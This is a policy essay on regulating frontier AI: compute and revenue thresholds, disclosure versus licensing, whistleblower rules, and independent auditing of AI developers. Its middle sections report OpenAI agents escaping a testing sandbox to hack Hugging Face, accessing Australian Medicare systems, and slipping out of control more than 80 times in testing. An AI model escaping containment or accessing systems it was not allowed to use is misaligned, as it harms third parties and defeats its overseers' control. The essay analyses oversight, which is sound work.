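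Legislators have combined the two approaches, using a compute test to decide who is covered and a company test to decide who has the heavier duties. This leaves a gap that a purely company-based law would not, because both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply a developer's safety framework only to its frontier models. A future model like o1-mini could therefore fall outside the framework even though OpenAI made it.

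### How quickly does a fixed threshold go out of date?

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing. Suppose they divide the amount they need by r each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today will then take, after t years,

10^26 ÷ r^t

If the requirement halves every year, r is 2, and after two years the same capability takes 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold. If r is 3, it takes about 1.1 × 10^25, or a ninth. These rates are assumed, but even at the slower one, many models can do what regulated models did two years earlier and have no obligations under any of the three measures. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where the small o3-mini equaled the full-size o1 at math and coding after only a few months, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out.

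Computing also gets cheaper. Suppose a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today and the price falls by 30 percent a year. The run will cost $49 million in two years and $24 million in four, so companies well behind the leaders will start to cross the threshold. SB 1047's critics complained that a fixed number could capture routine work and also miss smaller models with worrying abilities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A late amendment added a minimum computing cost of $100 million to the bill's threshold. This would have exempted the $49 million run, even though the resulting model would be no safer than if the same run had cost $100 million.

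Much of the disagreement about whether the 10^26 threshold is too low or too high is about which models the law should cover. If it is meant to cover whichever models lead the field, the threshold has to rise as the field advances. But if it is meant to cover every model that could help kill 50 people, the threshold has to fall as such models become easier to train, unless defenses improve just as fast.

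### Who may move the threshold?

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General change the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the enacted law, only the legislature can change the definition, though the Department of Technology will recommend changes every year from 2027. The department is instructed to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier", which will usually mean recommending a higher threshold.

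The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower any of them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to consider whether an increase was warranted and publish the answer with reasons.

The clause is hard to reconcile with the instructions that accompany it. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others. The Under Secretary must also take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. But if the Under Secretary concluded that models trained with 10^25 operations now endanger thousands of people, the clause would leave no authority to cover them.

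This is a virtue to people who worry about officials' ambitions, because an agency that supervises five companies could not decide by itself to supervise fifty. A startup could also plan around the 10^26 threshold for as long as the statute lasted. Officials would otherwise have a constant reason to widen coverage, since they fear blame, as Yandle described. The sponsors call the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority "narrow" in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which is fair on this point.

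The clause does less against industry influence, because companies can benefit from a higher threshold. Raising the top tier's revenue test from $5 billion to $20 billion would free a company with $15 billion in revenue from continuous outside assessment, so that company would have a strong reason to ask for the change. The bill does make such a favor hard to hide. The Under Secretary would have to take public comments, and the new threshold would apply to every company and could not take effect for at least 180 days.

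Advocates of safety rules will read the clause as a ban on correcting mistakes. If dangerous models became cheap to train, only a new act of Congress could bring them under the law, and Congress has struggled to renew even CISA 2015, which hardly anyone opposes. Until then, their developers would not even have to report incidents. The review every two years wouldn't necessarily identify the problem either, since it only has to cover whether an increase is warranted.

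Which reading is right depends on what happens to the cost of developing dangerous capabilities, and the bill could prepare better for both outcomes. Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold only for developers that already meet the spending test. This would close the o1-mini gap by covering more models without covering more companies. For small developers, a reduction could lapse after a year unless Congress confirmed it. At the very least, the Under Secretary should have to state in the published review when a lower threshold is warranted, even without the power to impose one.

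### Do exemptions answer the charge about incumbents?

SB 53's heavier duties currently fall on about five to eight incumbents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, by the count in Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, likewise described that bill's targets as a "handful of companies", as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Under SB 53, a startup that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations owes a transparency report, but the report covers only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A startup that stays below 10^26 owes nothing. The law therefore directly raises the leaders' costs more than their challengers', whereas critics such as R Street expect safety rules to raise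 the costs of new competitors. Stigler found a similar tilt toward smaller firms in oil import quotas, which favored small refiners.

The revenue test is unlikely to discourage growth. Suppose the heavier duties cost $5 million a year, and a company with $490 million in revenue expects to grow by 50 percent. It would have to give up more than $200 million in sales to avoid them. The compute test is more likely to change behavior, because a developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations can trim it slightly and lose very little. But doing so avoids only the lightest duties.

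Companies can't easily avoid being classed as large by splitting up, because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both include the revenue of affiliates. A small laboratory controlled by a large group is therefore classed as large too, which might make some founders less willing to sell a controlling stake. The size of the federal penalties is a more serious worry for startups. The FRONTIER Act allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day against any frontier developer, whatever its size. A small company that filed a required report a week late could in theory owe $7 million, though a court might well order less.

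The other reply is that today's exemptions won't last. Critics can cite SB 53's own findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Inflation will also lower the real value of the revenue threshold without a vote. At 3 percent a year, $500 million in ten years will be worth about $372 million in today's money. The federal clause would prevent an official, but not Congress, from extending the rules to smaller companies.

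Still, the prediction that rules will spread to small developers is an objection only if they spread for no good reason. If a company with thirty employees could train a model that helps people make biological weapons, few advocates would want to exempt it, and some critics might agree. So the exemptions protect competition with little loss of safety only while dangerous capabilities remain expensive, which may not be long at the rates assumed above. For now, the claim that safety rules inevitably favor incumbents doesn't fit well with who is covered by these three measures, though it may be partly right about laws that license everyone.

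### What about laboratories with money but no customers?

A revenue test can also exempt highly valued companies. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reached a valuation of $32 billion before it had sold a product. If such a laboratory trained a frontier model, SB 53 would not require it to publish a safety framework. New York's original test would have covered it once its computing costs passed $5 million for one model and $100 million in total, but the state dropped that test to match California. The draft Great American AI Act had a larger gap because it relied on revenue alone, so a laboratory that trained frontier models but had no sales would have had no obligations under it.

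The FRONTIER Act closes most of that gap. Its basic duties have no revenue test, so any developer past 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents. For the higher tiers, the bill adds the spending tests and counts AI spending no matter how a company's accountants classify it.

But a developer must meet both the spending test and the revenue test to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion over three years and had no revenue would have only the basic duties. It would not have to publish a safety framework, undergo an annual audit or register with the federal government. The middle tier's revenue test isn't needed to protect ordinary startups, because they don't spend $1 billion on AI in three years. It exempts only developers that have spent at least that much and taken in no more than $50 million, so Congress could delete it without adding to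 anyone else's duties.

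## Can disclosure take the place of approval before release?

The power to approve models before release is the biggest one a legislature can withhold from an AI regulator. Many advocates of safety rules would rely on disclosure instead.

Suppose a developer finishes a model that it expects to earn $10 million a day. Under pre-approval, it submits its test results to an office and waits. If the review takes a month, the developer loses $300 million in sales. The official in charge can lengthen the review by asking for one more test, and a rival gains from every extra day. At the simplified capture model's rate of ten cents on the dollar, the developer could offer the official favors worth up to $30 million to skip the wait, which is six times what the official in that model gained by being honest.

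Under disclosure, the developer decides when to release the model, so no official can sell it an earlier date. It publishes its safety framework and test results, and later reports any serious incidents. An official could still agree to overlook a false report, but that favor is worth much less than an earlier release. Late amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. A developer would spend at most $1 million to avoid one such penalty, and the favor would be worth $100,000 to the official.

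But a small penalty also gives the developer little reason to be truthful. If an alarming test result would delay release by a month, the developer loses $300 million by publishing it and risks a $1 million penalty by hiding it. Disclosure can therefore replace approval only if people outside the regulator respond to what developers publish and somebody finds out when they omit something.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

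The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described this kind of supervision in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). They argued that legislators were supervising federal agencies, despite scholars' complaints that Congress neglected the job, but mostly by a method that took less of their time and effort. In this "fire alarm" oversight, legislators give citizens and interest groups the means to inspect an agency's decisions and challenge them, then wait for complaints, so other people do most of the searching. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine a sample of decisions on their own initiative, which uses up time on decisions that upset nobody and misses many that do.

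Pre-approval requires inspecting every model before release, while disclosure relies on outsiders who can spot problems, and different groups can use the same document differently. If a model causes harm, a victim's lawyer can use the developer's framework to show that the developer promised a safeguard and left it out. An insurer can charge more to a developer with poor results. Journalists can compare a company's promises with its behavior, and rivals know enough to spot a misleading test. Legislators can learn which dangers are real before they write stricter rules. Even R Street's "private ordering" needs some disclosure, since insurers and rating agencies can't price risks that developers hide.

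"Fire alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints from the people affected, works best when they know they have something to complain about. A farmer knows when an agency has refused a subsidy, but nobody outside an AI company can object to a test result that the company left out of its report. Disclosure laws therefore depend on employees to report such omissions.

Whistleblower laws often protect employees who report something illegal, but a company that breaks a voluntary safety promise may not have broken any law. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed making it unlawful for a developer to lie about whether it follows its own framework. An employee who reported such a lie would then be reporting a legal violation, so existing protections would apply. In the capture model, the developer would also have to keep every member of the testing team silent. But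 many of them may own shares in the company, so they too could lose money if the result came out.

SB 53 adds its own whistleblower protections. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update whistleblowers every month. Once an employee alleges retaliation, the employer has the burden of proof. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing risk, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may not qualify. Late amendments also removed contractors, who could include outside testers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the changes weakened safeguards critics had wanted.

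### Why some advocates chose disclosure

Disclosure appealed to people who disagreed about stricter rules. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, and Dean Ball is the policy analyst who later co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies. They disagreed about SB 1047, but a few weeks after Newsom vetoed it they published a joint proposal, FAI's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They worried that only a few companies knew what AI could do, so that the public might pass "clueless laws" or fail to act when it should. They wanted developers to:

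- announce when a model first reaches a major new capability, perhaps anonymously through a government institute
- publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow
- publish a "safety case", which argues that a model will not cause a catastrophe, with sensitive parts removed
- give whistleblowers roughly the protection that SB 1047 would have given them

No regulator would have to approve the safety case. Outside scientists would read it and point out mistakes.

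Anthropic made a similar proposal in 2025, arguing that detailed government standards would be counterproductive because methods of testing models go out of date within months. It also noted that several developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and that a law would stop them from withdrawing them later. A public-choice critic would notice that Anthropic was asking the government to require something Anthropic already did. The proposal may still be good, but Anthropic's support does little to show that it would demand much of developers.

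The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gave the official version of the argument in June 2025. In it, experts whom Newsom had asked for advice after his veto recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". One of their historical examples was tobacco, where companies knew much more about the harm than the public did. State senator Scott Wiener then expanded his bill, SB 53, to follow the report, and announced the change in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

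Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Disclosure is supposed to produce evidence in the meantime. On this view, that evidence might eventually show that approval before release is necessary, so choosing disclosure now doesn't rule out licensing later.

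### The case for licensing

Supporters of licensing reply that the evidence may come from a disaster. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, gives three reasons for concern: dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, developers find it hard to prevent misuse of a model after release, and those abilities can spread quickly. The paper recommends safety standards and reporting requirements, and suggests that governments also consider licensing. If a developer publishes a model's weights and then discovers that the model helps people make viruses, it can report the problem but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

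Disclosure can stop a particular harm only if

time to notice + time to report + time to respond < time until the harm is done

A company that learns its chatbot gives bad medical advice can fix it after a few weeks and still prevent most of the harm, but a cyberattack on a hospital might be over in a day.

The most famous example in favor of approval comes from drug regulation. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the company's evidence of safety was poor. Worldwide, women who had taken the drug gave birth to more than 10,000 children with severe birth defects, but very few of them were in the United States. Doctors abroad warned about the drug, and its German maker withdrew it in late 1961, but the harm to those children was permanent.

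One success doesn't settle how much discretion to give reviewers, because the patients who suffer while a useful drug waits for approval are much harder to count. Kelsey could also ask for evidence that medical researchers already knew how to produce. Researchers still disagree about how to test for catastrophic risks from AI, so an AI license would probably be weaker evidence of safety than a drug approval.

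Approval before release can also block some lawsuits that would expose safety problems. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device before sale blocks many state lawsuits over its safety. If Congress gave approved AI models the same protection, victims would lose a way to challenge developers, and developers would have a reason to want licensing.

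Some harms also happen before a developer would apply for a license to release a model. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the models were experimental and the attack lasted about two and a half days. An office that approved finished models would have had nothing to review yet. To prevent this attack, government would have needed a say over how OpenAI tested its models. In August, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 cover the monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*.

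### Toxic chemicals and restaurant grades

The best-known American disclosure law created the Toxics Release Inventory. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress passed a law in 1986 that required factories to report every year how much of each listed chemical they released, but set no limit on those releases. On the day in 1989 when the Environmental Protection Agency published the first figures, companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value, James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995). Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

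Some of that fall was probably not real. Companies reported their own figures and often estimated them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the reported declines did not always match. Bennear (2008) calculated that up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts might have come from factories that dropped below the reporting threshold and stopped reporting. AI laws with a compute threshold could produce a similar false decline as more efficient training takes models below the threshold.

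Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied many such laws in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and concluded that disclosure works when it becomes part of decisions people already make. Readers have to notice the information, understand it and act differently. The organization that disclosed it then has to notice their response and improve. In Los Angeles, for example, restaurants have had to post their hygiene grades since 1998. Diners see the grade while choosing where to eat and can easily go elsewhere.

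Even this example is less certain than it once seemed. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 percent. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) showed that the result did not hold up with better data and methods. A huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades arrived, so admissions would have fallen anyway.

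Frontier AI fits the conditions in *Full Disclosure* poorly. Safety frameworks are long and technical, and they have no common unit of measurement, such as pounds of a chemical. A bigger problem is that most of the people who choose a model are not the people it might harm. A software company has little reason to switch models after reading that its current one could help somebody make a pathogen, because its own programmers won't use it for that. Disclosure is more likely to influence insurers, who might have to pay for the damage, and government buyers, who can refuse a contract.

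Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more skeptical. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that people mostly ignore or misunderstand the disclosures that laws require, and that new disclosures keep piling up. Legislators like disclosure anyway because it looks like action and costs the government little. Ben-Shahar and Schneider write mainly about ordinary people making unfamiliar choices, such as about mortgages or medical treatment, so their argument applies less to documents that experts read. But their point about legislators does apply to AI, because a company that wants to avoid stronger rules might support a transparency law that looks like action, which would be the weak regulation that most of Wei's interviewees feared.

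### What have AI developers disclosed?

Before SB 53 took effect, AI companies seemed to be disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. They revealed least about their training data and computing power. The two averages are not fully comparable, because the new edition changed its criteria and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But Meta, which both editions covered, fell from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also reports this drop, and concludes that transparency depends mostly on each company's priorities and much less on industry-wide incentives. This is a fairly good argument for making some disclosure compulsory.

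Anthropic published a compliance framework shortly before California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Within six weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk on the company's own scale. The group alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

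OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the model needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and it called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous". It had no definitive way to measure that independence, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. OpenAI therefore interpreted a rule it had written and decided whether that rule applied to its own model.

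Disclosure partly succeeded here. The Midas Project could make its accusation within days because OpenAI had published both its framework and a safety report on the model. But outsiders could not check OpenAI's judgment about the model's independence. The state Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and the claim remains an allegation.

The dispute also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish but leaves much of the content to them. A developer is much safer promising "appropriate measures" than three specific safeguards, because it could be caught leaving one of the three out. Another late amendment excuses false statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith, which makes vagueness even more useful. California could limit this by requiring a minimum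 level of detail, and Ziosi and colleagues list how much detail frameworks should contain among the questions the state has to settle.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, criticizes the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance. It says California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. This resembles what McCubbins and Schwartz call "fire-alarm" oversight, in which the government relies on others to report problems. ARI's objection is that the law lacks "police-patrol" oversight, in which the government routinely looks for violations itself.

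Developers can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. Some redactions are clearly right, because a full account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen would be dangerous. But the company first decides what to remove, and readers can't check whether a redaction was justified without seeing the missing text. Anthropic (2026) later suggested having an outside evaluator read the unredacted document and say publicly whether the redactions were appropriate.

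Other information never reaches the public. Developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the late amendments made those summaries confidential. Skadden adds that the state will publish incident reports only as anonymized yearly totals and summaries. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank with officials, but it also keeps journalists, insurers and rivals from responding to the information, again leaving only officials able to act on it.

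### The Medicare portal breach

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its earlier tests and found another breach. In June, one of its agents had gained access to four Australian government systems, including a statistics page for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on reporting by the *Guardian* and others.

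| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent gained access | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI found the breach | About 58 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
| September 11 | Somebody at the agency read the email | 85 |
| September 15 | The agency told Australia's cyber-intelligence service | 89 |
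| September 22 | The agency first asked OpenAI for details | 96 |

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI agreed that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. But OpenAI didn't notice the breach until more than eight of the twelve weeks had passed, and Services Australia then took 12 days to ask for details. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that also show delays in Canberra. A harmful attack lasting less than three months would have ended before anyone followed up.

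SB 53 would probably have made little difference, because late amendments had limited reports of loss of control to cases where somebody is hurt. Anthropic's 2026 framework keeps that limit and would give a developer 15 days from discovery to report. Even if that deadline had applied, the report would have come only about a week and a half earlier, and it would have gone to an American agency.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A month later, California's complaint said that OpenAI had admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap suggests that OpenAI's voluntary disclosures left out many incidents.

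The state obtained the larger number through an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint alleges that the company responded mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed technical and independent reports. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

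Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that Bonta sued on November 16 under California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. Both laws are much older than SB 53. A central claim is that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it tested its models safely. If the state wins, companies will have a stronger reason to keep the promises they publish, but also a reason to publish fewer promises unless the law requires them.

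### Can a state require a company to describe its risks?

Compulsory disclosure faces a legal obstacle in the United States because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. The main AI case so far concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law forced it to speak and took its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment (Sokhansanj 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

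xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The case has since reached an appeals court. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, joined a brief defending the law, partly because information about training data can help reveal market concentration. In April 2026 xAI also brought a constitutional challenge to Colorado's broader AI law (Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*).

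Courts have been more willing to let governments make companies disclose facts than opinions. In Zauderer (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertisements, within limits. But in NetChoice v. Bonta (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California rule requiring online companies to report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material, because it thought the rule forced companies to give opinions on a contested subject.

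A developer could use the same argument against a duty to assess whether its model might cause a catastrophe. A duty to report a release date or a completed test seems much less vulnerable to that challenge. SB 53 lets developers describe their own methods in their own words, which may help it survive in court but also lets them publish vague frameworks. If a state required franker judgments about risk, the documents would be more useful, but the law would probably be harder to defend.

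Licensing might not be easier to defend. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that export licenses for encryption software restrained speech before it happened, which courts rarely allow. The court later withdrew the opinion, but lawyers could make a similar argument against licenses for AI models, and nobody knows yet how the Supreme Court would rule.

### A power to block that depends on published evidence

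By June 2026, Anthropic had declared in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and asked for government power to block or deter dangerous releases. One option in the accompanying framework would still let developers release models without prior approval. An agency could act only if a developer had not completed the required reports, if the independent evaluation was inadequate, or if either the developer's assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk, and it might need a court order.

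Anthropic's option would give a corrupt official far fewer chances to trade favors than pre-approval would. Suppose one release in twenty gives the agency grounds to act. The official could then trade a favor only over that release, rather than over all twenty. The agency could also respond sooner than a legislature, and in emergencies it might get a temporary order before a court had heard the whole case. That might still be too late for a model whose weights were already public, so the argument for licensing retains some force for those releases.

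The arrangement also gives developers a reason to write reassuring reports. Admitting a significant risk gives the government grounds to block a model, while calling the risk low lets the developer keep selling it. The more power a law attaches to these reports, the stronger that incentive becomes, and the more the law depends on an evaluator who can contradict the developer.

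## Who can check AI companies without depending on them?

An evaluator who calls a model dangerous may cost its developer hundreds of millions of dollars in delayed sales. If the developer picked the evaluator, pays the fee and decides whom to hire next year, the evaluator has a strong reason to find the model safe. Whether an evaluator can safely report bad news depends mostly on the answers to six questions.

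| Question | How a developer could gain influence | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | By picking a lenient one | A random draw, or a choice by somebody else |
| Who pays? | By taking next year's fee elsewhere | A flat fee from a fund that all developers pay into |
| What may the evaluator see? | By showing only favorable evidence | A legal right to examine records and models and to question staff |
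| Who receives the findings? | By editing or burying the report | Delivery straight to a regulator, with a public version |
| Who can dismiss the evaluator? | By replacing a critic | A fixed term, with dismissal only for stated reasons |
| What is the evaluator liable for? | By threatening to sue over a critical report | Protection for honest findings, penalties for hiding evidence |

Liability is probably the hardest of these to get right. Evaluators will soften their reports if they fear a lawsuit from every developer they criticize, but they have little reason to be careful if nobody can sue them. According to the Cato Institute, the draft Great American AI Act would make a licensed auditor liable only for "willful misconduct". That standard would protect honest auditors, but it would also protect careless ones.

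### Auditing factories in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, that provides good evidence on what makes auditors honest. Since 1996, a court had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the state's pollution board. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row.

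But the plants chose the auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Random assignment put 233 of them in a treatment group and left 240 under the old system. The treatment changed four things:

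- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced and repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

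Near the end, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of those plants met the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges', apparently because auditors who made up readings chose legal numbers that were not low enough to look suspicious.

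Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as legal. The treatment cut false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more honestly at the treatment plants, so the improvement came from their incentives rather than from selecting more honest firms.

The plants in the treatment group also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the pollution board reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit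 had little to fear from an honest audit. An honest evaluation of an AI model will likewise change a developer's behavior only if somebody is prepared to act on it.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the treatment group got them all. They probably depend on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant, and a random draw does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They also warn that the experiment lasted only two years, and that the people repeating the readings might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors.

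### Credit ratings before 2008

Duflo and colleagues knew of no other market in which audited companies did not hire their auditors directly. Credit ratings are the most expensive example of companies hiring their own evaluators. Before 2008, banks that turned home loans into securities chose and paid the agency that rated those securities. Investors relied on the ratings because few could examine thousands of mortgages themselves. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

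Some of those ratings were honest mistakes, since hardly anyone expected house prices to fall nationwide. But two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that the fees mattered too. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them. The gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that charged issuers with one that charged investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

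Duflo and colleagues conclude from the American experience that reputation is not reliable enough without oversight, even in a market with a few famous rating agencies. They accept that such concentrated markets give auditors better incentives than a market like Gujarat's, with dozens of small audit firms. AI developers will probably also have only a few evaluators to choose from, and this history gives little reason to rely on reputation alone.

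Reforms have mostly left issuers free to choose which agencies rate their securities. A 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general required banks to pay the agencies upfront, so an agency lost less money if its strictness led a bank to take the deal elsewhere. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to new securities. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required regulators to study the idea, and issuers still choose their own agencies.

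### Certifiers that developers may join

Dean Ball's proposal also lets developers choose their certifier, but tries to deter them from choosing a lenient one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would have a government commission license private certifiers. Each certifier would publish its own safety and security standards and audit its clients once a year. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. If a criminal used a certified model to defraud pensioners, for example, the pensioners could sue the criminal but not the developer.

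Ball compares AI models to telephones and electricity, whose suppliers do not have to compensate the victims of every crime that involves their products. The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the July 2026 attack.

Certifiers might compete for clients by being lenient. Ball expects that letting the commission revoke a negligent certifier's license would prevent this, because all the certifier's clients would lose their legal protection at once. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

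How well this works depends on the chance of revocation. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $20 million a year, and losing the legal protection would cost it $500 million. The lenient certifier is the better choice whenever the chance of revocation is below

$20 million ÷ $500 million = 4 percent a year

The commission may also become less willing to revoke a certifier's license as the certifier gains clients. If three of the five largest developers used the same certifier, revoking its license would expose all three to lawsuits, and all three would lobby against it. A lenient certifier might therefore be least likely to lose its license when it has attracted most of the industry.

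The commission is the other obvious target for capture. Its members would include the heads of technical agencies and appointees of Congress and the president. Ball would limit it to licensing certifiers, investigating them and revoking their licenses, with no broad power to write rules, so it would have fewer favors to trade. But since Trump v. Slaughter, a president could probably dismiss the members of such a federal commission at will.

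Ball also expects certifiers to hire some experts from AI companies, some of whom will own shares in those companies. Possible remedies include making staff sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience.

Protecting developers who join from lawsuits weakens another outside check on them. A milder version of the plan would give full protection only below some threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, developers could lose the protection entirely or keep only a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. This version seems better for catastrophic risks because it preserves lawsuits where a certifier's mistake would do the most harm.

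### A compulsory market for regulation

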